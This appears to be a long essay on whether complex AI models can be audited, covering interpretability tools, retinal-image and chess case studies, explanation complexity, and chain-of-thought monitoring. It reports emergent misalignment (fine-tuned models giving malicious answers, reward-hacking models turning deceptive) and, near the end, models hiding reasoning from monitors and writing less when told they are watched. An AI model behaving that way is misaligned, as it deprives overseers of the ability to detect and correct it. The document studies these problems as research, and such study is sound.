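Most of the failures described so far come from particular tools, and they are not evidence that a language model's decisions have no readable explanation. Some features vanish at a cutoff because of the selection rule, and graphs leave out attention because their designers chose to hold it fixed. Researchers can write labels longer than three words, and they can replace the tests that random directions nearly pass with better ones.

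The cause of the differences between training runs is harder to identify. Korznikov and colleagues note that recovering a dictionary from data is a hard problem and may have more than one solution. If so, better training will not always lead to the same features. But TopK recovered almost every feature in the easiest artificial case, so the difficulty depends on the data as well as the method. Two dictionaries can also support the same conclusion about what a model relies on without matching feature by feature.

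A stronger reason for doubt is that making an account more complete also makes it less simple. Larger dictionaries leave less unexplained, but Ameisen and colleagues found that the features in larger dictionaries are more specific, so an account needs more of them. Even after pruning, a graph for a single prompt often has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges. Still, nobody has proved that no readable account exists for a language model, which would require showing that every sufficiently accurate description is too long, whatever building blocks it uses.

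A readable summary of how a model adds can be far simpler than a full account. "Estimate the size and work out the last digit" correctly predicts the effects of some interventions, but in the smaller 18-layer model, Ameisen and colleagues counted 2,931 features that were prominent in two-digit addition alone.

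## When an unexplained correlation becomes human knowledge

Eye doctors have examined retinas since the mid-1800s, but they did not know that a photograph of one could reveal the patient's sex. In 2018, Poplin and colleagues reported a network that predicted sex from such photographs with an AUC of 0.97. *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning* (Korot, Pontikos and colleagues, 2021) suggests that the cue may stay hidden because people cannot combine patterns across billions of pixels as well as a network can.

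Whether people have recovered such a relation depends on whether they must be able to predict the network's answers, use the relation without the network, or explain why it holds. People can often do one of these without the others.

### Measuring the retina by hand

Yamashita's group at Kagoshima University started with properties that eye doctors already had names for. They measured the angles of the main blood vessels, the shape of the optic disc (where the optic nerve leaves the eye) and the color of the retina around it. They then fitted a weighted sum of these measurements to predict sex. It achieved an AUC of 0.78 in about 110 adults with an average age of 26.

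The group later applied the method to 1,653 healthy eyes of people aged 40 or over from Kumejima, a Japanese island, using 42 measurements (Yamashita, Asaoka and colleagues, 2026, *Association between fundus sex index and hypertension, diabetes mellitus, and smoking*). They found that, on average, women have more oval optic discs, vessels closer to the fovea (the center of sharp vision) and a greener retina around the disc than men.

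| Method | AUC | Photographs used for training | Average age of people tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poplin's network | 0.97 | 1,779,020 | 57 |
| Korot's network | 0.93 | 173,819 | 56 |
| Measurements, young adults | 0.78 | 111 | 26 |
| Measurements, Kumejima | 0.80 | 1,653 | 53 |

The Kumejima figure of 80.4%, which the 2026 article calls an accuracy, must be an AUC. The formula's average score was 0.35 for men and 0.64 for women, with a standard deviation of 0.23 in each group. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, this gives an AUC of about 0.81 and an accuracy of only about 74%.

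The AUCs of 0.97 and 0.78 come from people of different ages and countries, and from training sets that differ in size by a factor of 16,000. The smaller study's AUC is also imprecise, with a margin of error from about 0.69 to 0.87 if half its participants were women. The Kumejima study avoids two of these problems because its participants were nearly as old as Poplin's and far more numerous than the young adults. Its AUC was barely higher than 0.78, so age and a small sample probably don't explain most of the gap.

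### What the gap may contain

The gap between an AUC of 0.80 and one of 0.97 is larger than it looks. If the network uses all the information in the 42 measurements, and its other evidence is independent of them, that other evidence would need an AUC of about 0.95 by itself to close the gap, assuming both are normally distributed.

Some of it may be finer versions of what the group measured. They recorded where each main vessel crossed a single circle around the disc, while a network can follow the vessel's whole course. Some may come from combinations that a weighted sum cannot express. Features nobody has defined may also contribute, as may confounders such as traces of mascara, which eye doctors have suggested, though not very seriously.

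Korot and colleagues tested their network on photographs taken with a different camera at a London eye hospital. It was right for 85.4% of eyes without disease at the fovea, close to its 86.5% on the original collection, so a quirk of one camera is an unlikely explanation. The test does not rule out mascara, which could affect photographs from either camera. The network was also right for 77.0% of photographs that specialists had set aside as too poor to grade. It may need less detail than a doctor, or use something other than the structures doctors look for.

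Dieck, Ibarra and colleagues (2020), in *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans*, looked for the missing features by testing one guess at a time. Their network classified 82.9% of photographs correctly by sex. Women usually have two X chromosomes, and each cell switches one off at random, which might leave a visible patchwork in the retina. One guess was that the network relied on this patchwork. Women with Turner syndrome have only one X chromosome and therefore no patchwork, so a network that relied on it should classify them as male. The network classified 33 of 36 such photographs as female, so the researchers rejected the guess.

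They then moved a gray square across each of 120 photographs and recorded how the network's output changed. Covering the area around the optic disc had a strong effect in 80% of them, and the center of the macula, where the fovea lies, mattered in about half. The researchers marked the disc and fovea by hand in 15,000 photographs, but the sizes and positions of the two were little help in telling men from women. After looking through hundreds of correctly classified photographs, they noticed that the angles between the vessels near the disc differed between the sexes.

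Color may explain part of the fovea's role. Heatmaps of Poplin's network had highlighted the fovea, so the Kumejima group measured color there and found that women's foveas were greener. But color can't be the whole explanation, because Dieck and colleagues had processed their photographs in a way that removed much of the color difference, and the macula still mattered to their network's predictions.

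Dieck and colleagues put a quiz online to find out whether people could use their findings. It explained visible differences such as the angle between two veins, gave 50 practice photographs with feedback and then tested people on 50 more. The 210 people who finished averaged 54%, slightly but reliably better than guessing, and the best reached around 70%. Eye doctors did no better than anyone else. The test was hard because people had to judge a few cues by eye. People with measuring software and a formula do far better.

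### Why men's and women's retinas might differ

If sex hormones cause the differences, they should be small in young children and grow around puberty. *Three-year changes in sex judgment using color fundus parameters* (Yamashita, Asaoka and colleagues, 2023) followed the same 109 schoolchildren, with new photographs every year and a new formula fitted for each age. The AUC was 0.56 at age 8.5, 0.46 at 9.5, 0.66 at 10.5 and 0.73 at 11.5.

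The dip at age 9.5 could be due to chance, because guessing would give anything from about 0.39 to 0.61 with this many children. It therefore doesn't need the article's explanation, which is that early differences cancel out those that come with puberty. The later rise is harder to attribute to chance and fits the hormone idea, although much else changes in those years.

The relation is easy to write down as a list of weights, but no single measurement accounts for it. At age 11.5, only five of the 54 measurements differed significantly between boys and girls, and chance alone would produce two or three. Boys' and girls' values overlapped heavily even on those five. The formula did better when it also included measurements with no significant difference, much as the 10,000 weak measurements added up.

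The Kumejima data provided another test of the hormone idea, but the result was confusing. Female hormones are thought to protect against high blood pressure and diabetes. If they also make a retina look more feminine, women with these diseases should have less feminine retinas than women without them. Instead, their retinas were more feminine, with average scores of 0.68 against 0.63 for high blood pressure and 0.74 against 0.64 for diabetes. The researchers then split the women at age 50 and found the difference only in the older group. They suggest that high hormone levels had delayed the diseases until after menopause. This is possible, but they proposed it after seeing the result. When they analyzed all the factors together, only sex was significantly related to the score.

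Eye shape is the other possible explanation. Dieck and colleagues cite research that found women's eyeballs to be shaped more like rugby balls, which would bring the upper and lower vessels closer together. Eye length alone doesn't explain the differences. Vessels lie closer to the fovea in longer eyes, as they do in women, but the Kumejima group had found that longer eyes look more masculine overall. For now, researchers can describe and use several of the differences but can't confidently say what causes them.

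### Teaching AlphaZero's plans to grandmasters

AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself and became stronger than any human. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022) reports that researchers could still read many human concepts from its network. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for the concepts that people don't have.

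AlphaZero combines a network with a search through possible continuations. For a given position, the researchers took the line of play that the search preferred and an inferior line that it had also considered. They recorded the network's internal activity at each step $t$ as a list of numbers, $z_t^{+}$ for the better line and $z_t^{-}$ for the worse. They then looked for a direction $v$, with as few nonzero entries as possible, that satisfies

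$$v\cdot z_t^{+} > v\cdot z_t^{-}\quad\text{at every step } t.$$

Such a direction represents something that the better line has more of throughout. For plans that work by avoiding something, the researchers reversed the inequality. To find advanced ideas, they used positions where two late versions of AlphaZero chose different moves.

Most of the directions were useless, so the researchers filtered them twice. They first tested whether another network could learn the concept each direction represented. They took an early version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the final version's move in positions where the concept applied, trained it on some of these positions and tested it on others. As a control, they trained the same early version on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This stage eliminated 97.6% of the directions. They then tested for novelty, keeping a direction only if they could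 reconstruct it more accurately from the network's activity on AlphaZero's own games than from its activity on grandmasters' games. This removed 27.1% of the remaining directions.

The control results complicate the idea that the concepts are separate. Students trained on a concept's positions improved more than the controls did, both on that concept and on random positions. The selected positions may simply have been better for learning chess in general.

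Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then solved puzzles built from 13 of the concepts. They first worked without help, then studied AlphaZero's solutions to the same puzzles, and finally tried new puzzles for the same concepts. Nobody gave them a name or description of any concept.

| Grandmaster | Solved before teaching | Solved after teaching |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
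| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together the grandmasters went from 25% to 47%. They improved on eight concepts, stayed level on three and got worse on two, for an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept. The article gives a standard error of 0.12, but it must be at least about 0.3, because the 13 changes are whole numbers with that average and that mix of gains and losses. The average gain is therefore at most 2.7 standard errors from zero, which is still decent evidence that the grandmasters improved.

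The result is weaker evidence that the grandmasters learned these particular concepts. The control with random positions applied only to the student network. No grandmaster studied a random set of AlphaZero's moves, so the players may have learned a more general lesson, such as to look harder for strange moves. Schut and colleagues raise this possibility, though they think players at this level are less prone to it.

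In one puzzle the grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural central square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move that weakened the black king, then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The weakness later made it possible to give up the queen for two lesser pieces and a long-term advantage. A strong player can follow every step, but the researchers found it hard to say what the puzzle had in common with others for the same concept. The grandmaster who studied that concept solved none of four puzzles beforehand and two of four afterward.

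### Why insecure code made a model malicious

Researchers have had more success explaining a relation that surprised them in language models. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code. They then asked it questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. About 20% of its answers were malicious, including claims that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave no such answers. This spread of bad behavior from a narrow task is called emergent misalignment.

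Training on insecure code did not make the model broadly malicious when the user in the training examples had asked for insecure code, for instance to teach a class. Betley and colleagues suspected that the effect depended on the intent that the answers seemed to reveal.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, got the same effect by training on bad advice about health, law, car repair and other subjects. To find the cause, they compared GPT-4o's internal activity before and after the training, using a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features. They took the 1,000 features whose activity had risen most, added each feature's direction to the original model's activity, and checked how the answers changed.

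The feature with the strongest effect responded to quotations from morally dubious characters and to role-play prompts meant to defeat a model's safeguards. The researchers called it the "toxic persona" feature. Adding its direction made the original GPT-4o malicious, and subtracting it suppressed the malice in fine-tuned models. Several of the next strongest features concerned sarcasm, including sarcastic bad advice.

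These findings suggest an ordinary explanation. Text on the internet contains many villains and cynics, and a model learns to imitate them along with everyone else. Fine-tuning on harmful answers reinforces anything that makes such answers more likely, including the model's tendency to imitate a villain, and the villain's other habits come with it. This explanation also fits the result for insecure code that the user requested, since a helpful teacher would supply that too.

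The feature separated misaligned models from normal ones perfectly, but this was a fairly easy test because the researchers had used many of the same models to find it. Models trained on a mix of good and bad examples provide better evidence. When only 5% of the examples were bad, the feature was already more active, although the usual tests still found no malicious answers. Malicious answers appeared when 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was bad. The feature was also more active in a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks, which passed the main test for malice but had become more deceptive.

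The toxic persona feature explains only part of the misbehavior, however. Adding it led to more illegal suggestions but did not increase factual errors, and no single feature reproduced the full behavior of any fine-tuned model. Wang and colleagues also point out that their case was easy because the fault was known and obvious and they had a copy of the model from before it developed.

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open-weight models. Adding a single feature to a normal model made up to 62% of its answers misaligned. The researchers also searched a million web documents for the likely source of the features and found recurring stories about villains and domination. This finding supports Wang and colleagues' explanation of where the personas come from, which they had only proposed.

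*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) objects that such accounts rely on complicated and subjectively defined manipulations of a model's internal activity. The labels are subjective, but adding or subtracting a direction has the same effect whatever it is called. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports a more troublesome finding. In two earlier attempts to prevent emergent misalignment by penalizing these directions during training, the model learned the behavior by another route. The directions can therefore produce the behavior, but they aren't the only way to produce it. The paper's own method, which blocks a set of directions completely, still worked after a second pass through the data.

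### Predicting, using and explaining

The retina quiz shows how a person can use a relation without being able to predict the network. Dieck and colleagues compared how confidently people and the network classified the same photographs, and found no significant correlation. People had learned something true about retinas, but this didn't help them much in predicting which photographs the network would classify less confidently. Likewise, a measurement formula could match a network's overall AUC while making quite different mistakes.

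In the chess experiment, it is hard to tell whether the grandmasters could use what they had learned or only predict AlphaZero's moves. An answer counted as correct only if it matched AlphaZero's move, so a grandmaster could pass just by learning to predict those moves, while an equally good alternative was marked wrong. Having the grandmasters play out such positions against a strong opponent would test whether they had become better at chess.

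Researchers can increase or reduce emergent misalignment, which is the closest they come to using the relation. Their predictions are less precise. They can infer from a rise in the toxic persona feature that a model may misbehave, but not which question will trigger the misbehavior.

Knowing why a relation holds is the most demanding of the three, but it helps people judge where the relation will stop holding. If hormones shape the retina, hormone treatment might change a retina's score, which somebody could check. Someone who had only the list of 42 weights would have no reason to expect this. The villain account likewise explains why the same insecure code should be harmless when a user asks for it. The grandmasters have no such explanation, so they would have to find out by trial where AlphaZero's plans stop working.

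### Physics that no physicist can follow

Mario Krenn, who researches AI for physics at the University of Tübingen, expects computers to produce solutions that physicists can no longer understand. Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Explores Whether Humans Can Understand What AI Learns* (2026) summarizes his view from an excerpt of Grace Huckins's book *The Prediction Revolution*. Krenn calls the prospect of such solutions the "dystopia of future science" and finds it unacceptable, because the whole aim of physics is to understand things from first principles. He doesn't think it is inevitable, and hopes new tools, perhaps themselves based on AI, will break the solutions into manageable pieces.

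Been Kim of Google DeepMind, who worked on the chess experiment, wants to teach people at least some of what networks have learned. She borrows from education the idea of a zone of proximal development, meaning the things learners can't yet do alone but can do with help. The experiment used world champions because they were the people most likely to be able to learn AlphaZero's ideas with help.

Kim's experiment succeeded if people could apply an idea, even if they couldn't put it into words. Krenn would call that a failure, because a physicist has to say why a solution works. Newsroom America also reports that the magazine doubts the method would carry over to science, which has no obvious equivalent of chess puzzles and requires researchers to explain their methods to colleagues.

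None of the cases supports the stronger claim that some learned relations will always be beyond human understanding. Most of the signal in the retina is still unidentified, but researchers have identified several parts of it within a few years, using little more than image software and regression. Krenn's manageable pieces may not satisfy him, though. A grandmaster can check AlphaZero's queen sacrifice and agree with every move, yet still not know what idea connects it to the next puzzle.

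## Why greater complexity can reduce auditability

Krenn's fear of solutions that no physicist can follow is one instance of a general argument about complexity. Applied to audits, it runs as follows:

1. More complex models use more relations between inputs and answers, and more interactions among them.
2. A faithful explanation of a decision must include every relation and interaction that affects it.
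3. An auditor can absorb only so much information.
4. Therefore, beyond some level of complexity, no explanation is both faithful and usable.

Two inputs interact when the effect of one depends on the value of the other, as with the missed payment and the address in the loan example. The argument also needs the unstated assumption that nobody can compress the relations into a shorter rule without making the explanation less faithful.

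### Twenty yes-or-no inputs

Suppose a model makes its decision from 20 yes-or-no inputs. If each input acts alone, an auditor has 20 effects to study. If inputs can also interact, there are 190 pairs and 1,140 triples to study as well. If any combination may matter, the auditor has to consider all 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, cases. Reading one case per second would take twelve days without a break. With 40 inputs, there are 780 pairs, 9,880 triples and about 1.1 trillion cases, which would take almost 35,000 years to read at the same rate.

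These figures count everything a decision could depend on, but it may depend on far less. For example, the rule "say yes if at least 11 of the 20 inputs are yes" covers all 1,048,576 cases in one sentence.

Short rules like this are rare. A model that answers yes or no in each case could follow any of $2^{1{,}048{,}576}$ rules, and there are far fewer short descriptions than that. Fewer than one rule in a thousand has a description shorter than 1,048,566 binary digits, or about 131,000 characters of text. Almost every possible rule therefore takes about as much text to state as the full table of answers.

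But training does not pick a rule at random from this collection. A network with 1,000 weights of 16 bits each completely describes its own rule in under 2% of the length of the table. The counting argument proves that explanations can become impossibly long, but researchers have to examine real models to find out whether they do.

### Size, depth, interaction and data

"Complexity" can refer to a model's size (how many weights it has), its depth (how many steps it computes in sequence), the interactions among its inputs, or the variety of relations in its training data. These need not increase together. The classifier that averages 10,000 weak measurements is large, but it computes its score in a single layer, with no interactions among the measurements.

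The rule "say yes if an odd number of the 20 inputs are yes" fits in one sentence, but all 20 inputs interact. An auditor who knows 19 of them still can't predict the decision, so an explanation of any single decision must mention every input.

Depth can make a description shorter. A deep model can apply the odd-number rule in 19 small steps, each combining the result so far with the next input. The shortest shallow description that lists the combinations leading to yes has 524,288 entries.

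Training data can make a model more complex without adding weights. The network that memorized random labels was no larger or deeper than one trained on the true labels, but what it learned cannot be summarized.

### How hard it is to compute an explanation

A short explanation may exist but can still be hard to find. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) compares how hard this is for different kinds of model. It defines one class of models as more interpretable than another for a given question if the answer is easier to compute for that class.

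The study covered three classes of models that turn yes-or-no inputs into a yes-or-no decision: decision diagrams, linear models and multilayer networks. Decision diagrams, which include decision trees, are flowcharts in which no path tests the same input twice.

| Question about a decision | Decision diagram | Linear model | Multilayer network |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the smallest change that reverses it? | Easy | Easy | NP-complete |
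| What is the smallest set of inputs that settles it? | NP-complete | Easy | $\Sigma_2^p$-complete |
| Does a given set of inputs settle it? | Easy | Easy | coNP-complete |
| With some inputs fixed, how many cases get a yes? | Easy | #P-complete | #P-complete |

A set of inputs settles a decision if the decision stays the same whatever values the other inputs take. "Easy" means that the time needed grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size. Nobody knows a method that fast for NP-complete problems, and most computer scientists believe none exists, but a proposed solution is quick to check. For coNP-complete problems, a counterexample is quick to check. Researchers believe that $\Sigma_2^p$-complete problems are harder than both, and that #P-complete problems, which ask for the number of solutions, are even harder.

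An auditor can find the smallest change that reverses a linear model's decision by sorting the inputs by how much they contribute and removing the largest first. Suppose a bank uses such a model to refuse a loan to anyone whose flags add up to 6 or more, and an applicant has flags worth 5, 3, 2 and 1. Removing the largest flag leaves 6, so she is still refused. Removing the next largest as well leaves 3, so she gets the loan, and the smallest change is two flags. In a multilayer network, removing one flag can change what another is worth, so sorting is no longer enough.

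Multilayer networks are hard to audit because they can compute anything a logical circuit can. For example, when every input is 0 or 1, a unit that calculates $\max(0,\ x_1+\dots+x_n-(n-1))$ outputs 1 if all $n$ inputs are 1 and 0 otherwise. Counting the inputs that a network classifies as positive is therefore at least as hard as counting the solutions of an arbitrary logical formula. Finding the smallest change to an input that changes the network's output is also hard. Barceló and colleagues showed this by constructing a network that encodes the known hard problem of finding the fewest points in a diagram that touch every line.

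The results only partly support common beliefs about which models are readable. Multilayer networks are never easier than the other two classes, and usually harder. But neither linear models nor decision diagrams are easier than the other on every question. Finding the smallest set of inputs that settles a decision is NP-complete even for decision trees, which people often regard as the most readable models. Counting is equally hard for linear models and networks by this measure, but a fast method can approximate the count for linear models, and under standard assumptions no such method exists for networks.

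All these problems are already hard for networks with only a few layers, so the table can't show whether depth matters. To study depth, Barceló and colleagues used a finer theory that treats the number of allowed changes as small. They proved that finding the smallest change is harder in this sense for networks with 36 layers than for networks with 6. More generally, it is harder for $9t+27$ layers than for $3t+3$, for every positive whole number $t$. The proof assumes that a certain series of complexity classes keeps getting harder, and it limits how many digits each weight may have. It doesn't settle whether the problem is harder for 10 layers than for 6. *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (2025) applies the same kind of analysis to ensembles, which combine the outputs of several models.

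### From the worst case to real networks

These theorems concern the worst case. If the standard assumptions hold, no method can quickly find the smallest change for every network. The smallest change may still be easy to find for a particular network, since there is no reason to expect one trained on loan records to encode a puzzle about points and lines. Barceló and colleagues call for research that focuses less on the worst case and more on what makes models hard to interpret in practice.

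Hardness also matters little for small models. A computer can run a small network on all 1,048,576 combinations of 20 binary inputs in seconds. With 300 inputs there are about 10⁹⁰ combinations, which is too many to test. But an auditor who cares only about changes to three inputs or fewer has about 4.5 million cases to try.

How hard an explanation is to compute also differs from how hard it is to understand. Finding the smallest change that reverses a network's decision might take a long search, even if that change is a single missed payment. Conversely, suppose the 10,000-measurement classifier output yes whenever more than half of its measurements pointed to yes. A program could instantly find a smallest set of inputs that settles a yes decision, but that set would have 5,001 members. Barceló and colleagues do not present their measure as the right definition of interpretability, because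 most definitions depend on what people find clear.

### Arithmetic by many small rules

Arithmetic is a useful test of whether language models use many relations, because a single short method can solve every problem. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, studied how four language models complete prompts such as "226 − 68 =". They replaced the activity of one component at a time with its activity on a different problem, such as "21 + 17 =", and measured how the probabilities of the two answers changed.

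In Llama 3 8B, about 200 neurons (1.5%) in each of the last 16 layers were enough to get arithmetic answers right. Many of these neurons followed a simple rule. One was active when the result of a subtraction was between 150 and 180, and it raised the scores of numbers in that range. Others responded to a property of a single input, such as whether the first number was even. Each neuron raised the right answer's score only slightly, but the effects added up. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics".

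A program matched 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation to a rule of this kind. Switching off all the neurons for one rule lowered accuracy from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points on problems where the rule applied, and by less on other problems. However, the labels are loose, because a neuron qualified if its activity overlapped with the rule on more than 60% of problems, and researchers had defined the rules by looking for patterns that made sense to them. The remaining 9%, or almost 300 neurons per operation, had no clear pattern.

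The model's mistakes are especially hard to audit. On the problems it got wrong, more neurons applied, on average, than on those it got right, but their combined push toward the right answer was slightly weaker. An auditor who asked why the model got a particular subtraction wrong would find no broken rule to point to.

This is good evidence that a language model can use thousands of relations for a task that needs only a few lines of instructions, but not that a better model would use more of them. A model that had learned the school method would make fewer mistakes and be much easier to explain, so a more capable model could be less complex on this task. Nikankin and colleagues looked for a shift to a simpler method during the training of another model, Pythia 6.9B, and did not find one. The model's rules developed gradually from the earliest version they tested and remained its main method.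 But the four models date from 2021 to 2024, and more capable ones may add differently.

### Bigger models and readable units

Researchers had reason to hope that bigger networks would be easier to interpret. A network with more units can give each feature its own unit, which reduces superposition. Networks trained on more pictures also make decisions more like people's, perhaps because they use more of the features that people use.

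Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, tested whether scale makes networks easier to interpret. They used nine image networks with between 6.8 million and 89 million weights and picked 84 units at random from each. For each unit, people saw nine pictures that strongly activated it and nine that hardly did, then judged which of two new pictures would activate it more. Thirty people judged each unit, and guessing would give a score of 50%.

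People scored about 80% for every network when the examples were real photographs. Scores were slightly lower for the newest designs than for GoogLeNet, the oldest and smallest. Training on 400 million pictures instead of 1 million did not raise scores overall, though it may have made later layers more readable and earlier ones less so. When the examples were images generated to activate a unit, scores tended to be lower for networks that classified photographs more accurately. With these images, people scored higher on a network trained to resist adversarial attacks than on most others, so the training method affected scores more than size did.

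The score of 80% also overstates how readable the units are, because the new pictures were the most extreme in the collection. When Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the test on two networks with slightly less extreme pictures, scores fell sharply, and with artificial examples they were close to chance. People had recognized what activates a unit most but had little idea how it behaves otherwise.

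The scores in the study hardly varied, so it does not support the idea that each part of a network becomes harder to understand as the network grows. But larger networks have more parts, and checking them all costs more. Zimmermann and colleagues estimated that testing all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units would cost about $25,000. At the same price per unit, testing the 30 million features of the transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku would cost over $100 million. The study tested only single units, and its largest network is tiny by current standards.

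Chris Olah, an Anthropic co-founder who helped start mechanistic interpretability research, has conjectured that interpretability rises and falls as models become more capable. Very simple models are easy to understand. Somewhat more capable ones are harder because they have learned confused versions of human concepts. As models approach human ability, their concepts become clearer and easier to recognize, but models far beyond human ability may develop concepts that people don't have.

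If Olah is right, greater complexity reduces auditability only in some ranges. The slight decline among Zimmermann and colleagues' newer networks would fit either downward stretch of the curve, but almost any comparison of a few models would fit some part of it. A proper test would compare many models of increasing ability on the same task to see whether the dip and the peak occur where the conjecture predicts. AlphaZero's chess concepts are the most natural candidates for the last stage of the curve, but grandmasters could apparently learn some of them.

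### Audits that ask one question

An audit rarely needs to cover everything that affects a decision. The auditor in the loan example can change the address and rerun the model without knowing what other relations affect the result.

The amount of work depends heavily on how general the question is. To prove that the address never matters for any applicant, an auditor who can only run the 20-input model must compare 524,288 pairs of cases. Each additional input doubles that number. Because the answer is just yes or no, the difficulty in this case is entirely in establishing it rather than understanding it.

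Questions about a model's internal workings can also be narrow. Arora and colleagues linked verb agreement to about 200 of a model's roughly 460,000 neurons. They report that they still found small circuits of neurons without using matched pairs of sentences, which matters to auditors because such pairs are often impossible to make for real-world behavior. But each new question may need its own search. Nikankin and colleagues found that about 45% of the important neurons for each arithmetic operation were important for that operation only, so an account of how a model adds leaves much of how it subtracts unexplained.

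An explanation can also leave out small influences if the auditor accepts some errors. This shortens it more when a few relations account for most of the classifier's output. With the 10,000 weak measurements, an explanation that reproduces the classifier's answer only 95% of the time would still have to list about 3,000 of them. A faithful explanation therefore need not include everything, but it may still be too long to read.

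### Explanations that only machines can read

The limit on what people can absorb matters only if a person has to follow the whole explanation, since a program can go through a million cases in seconds. Language models already label most of the features that sparse autoencoders find. The difficulty is then in checking the system that produces the explanations.

Some explanations are easy to check even if nobody understands how a program found them. If the program reports that removing two flags reverses a decision, the auditor can remove them and run the model. The result will be reliable even if the program is badly flawed. A claim that certain inputs guarantee a decision, whatever values the others take, is harder to confirm. A single counterexample would refute it, but failing to find one in a few thousand tries proves little when there are 10⁹⁰ cases. An auditor who relies on such programs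 therefore has reason to prefer questions whose answers can be tested directly.

Labels for internal features are harder to check. If people review 300 labels drawn at random from 30 million and find them all correct, they can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the labels are wrong. Almost 300,000 labels could still be wrong, possibly including those for the features that matter most to an audit.

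Zimmermann and colleagues hope to replace most human testing with an automatic measure that predicts how readable people would find a unit. They published their data for this purpose, but the two measures they tried, how concentrated a unit's activity was within a picture and how rarely the unit was active, did not predict people's scores. Even a successful measure would have the same limits as the human test it was based on. If it were trained only on people's judgments of extreme pictures, it would rate units as readable even when nobody understands their ordinary behavior.

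Nikankin and colleagues raise the opposite concern, that researchers impose their own categories on a model. Their program could find only rules that people had already thought of. A program that generated its own categories might describe the remaining 9% of neurons better, but an auditor would then have to learn those categories.

### Reasoning that models do not write down

Auditors of language models have also been able to look for explanations in the chain of thought that a model writes before it answers. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* reports that checking this text for misbehavior can be far more effective than checking only the model's actions and outputs. A language model usually calculates each token in a fixed number of layers, so it can solve longer problems by writing down intermediate results, which anyone can read, and continuing from there. If the model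 can take the same steps internally, it has less need to write them down.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, has followed this problem through 2026. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell from a system's actions, outputs and other evidence what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. In May, *Loss of Oversight*, by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, drew on 25 expert interviews to assess how models might become harder to audit. By December, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported that several properties that make models monitorable were weakening. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some were weakening faster than they had expected.

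*AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), an article from the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网), reports that AISI researchers tested how hard a mathematics problem models could solve without writing any working. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the best earlier model tested managed only 6-minute problems. These times are estimates of difficulty for a person and do not measure how many steps the network takes. Still, the increase means that a model can now complete a substantial piece of reasoning without leaving any text for an auditor to read.

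OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), by Jeffrey Wang and colleagues, traces part of this trend to pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text. A standard measure of success at this stage is perplexity. If the model gives the tokens that actually occur the probabilities $p_1,\dots,p_N$, its perplexity is

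$$\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p_i\Big).$$

A perplexity of 10 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. Wang and colleagues found that models with lower perplexity after pretraining are better at reasoning without writing out the steps. One likely reason is that much human text gives a result without the steps behind it, so a model that predicts such text well must do some of those steps internally.

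draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects further evidence of a strong correlation between the two. Perplexity usually improves together with a model's size and training data, so the correlation alone can't show which of them matters. But the finding has an uncomfortable implication either way, because developers pursue lower perplexity as a goal. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that most of a model's intelligence comes from pretraining, which he calls a "much simpler and less interpretable process" than the methods developers build around it. Pachocki is OpenAI's chief scientist.

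Depth may contribute as well. Astra uses recurrent depth, passing its internal activity through some of the same layers more than once, which makes the model deeper without adding weights. According to the commentary *Astra is hard to monitor*, OpenAI says that Astra became harder to monitor because it is more capable, not because of this design or any direct training pressure on the written reasoning. The commentary objects that OpenAI did not consider the pretraining data, which may now include many descriptions of how AI companies monitor their models. Wang and colleagues found that some changes of architecture improve unwritten reasoning, but this does not show that Astra's design does.

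Models are also getting better at controlling what they write. In AISI's tests, recent models were better than earlier ones at leaving out specified content when told to, though they struggled to do this over tens of thousands of words. AISI has no figures on how often models do this without being told to. 凤凰网 reports that OpenAI's agents wrote noticeably less reasoning when told that a monitor was watching. Wang and colleagues found that reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding successful answers) and training on text written by other models can increase this control. They describe control and unwritten reasoning as imperfect proxies for how well a model can be monitored. A model that can solve a problem without writing out its reasoning may still write it out when allowed to.

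Even when a model needs to write out its reasoning to solve a problem, the text can omit an important influence on its answer. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) tested four models from the Qwen 3 and Gemma 4 families. On a difficult diagnosis task, the patient's sex strongly affected the models' answers, but their reasoning almost never mentioned it. An auditor could discover this influence by changing the patient's sex and running the model again, but not by reading the reasoning.

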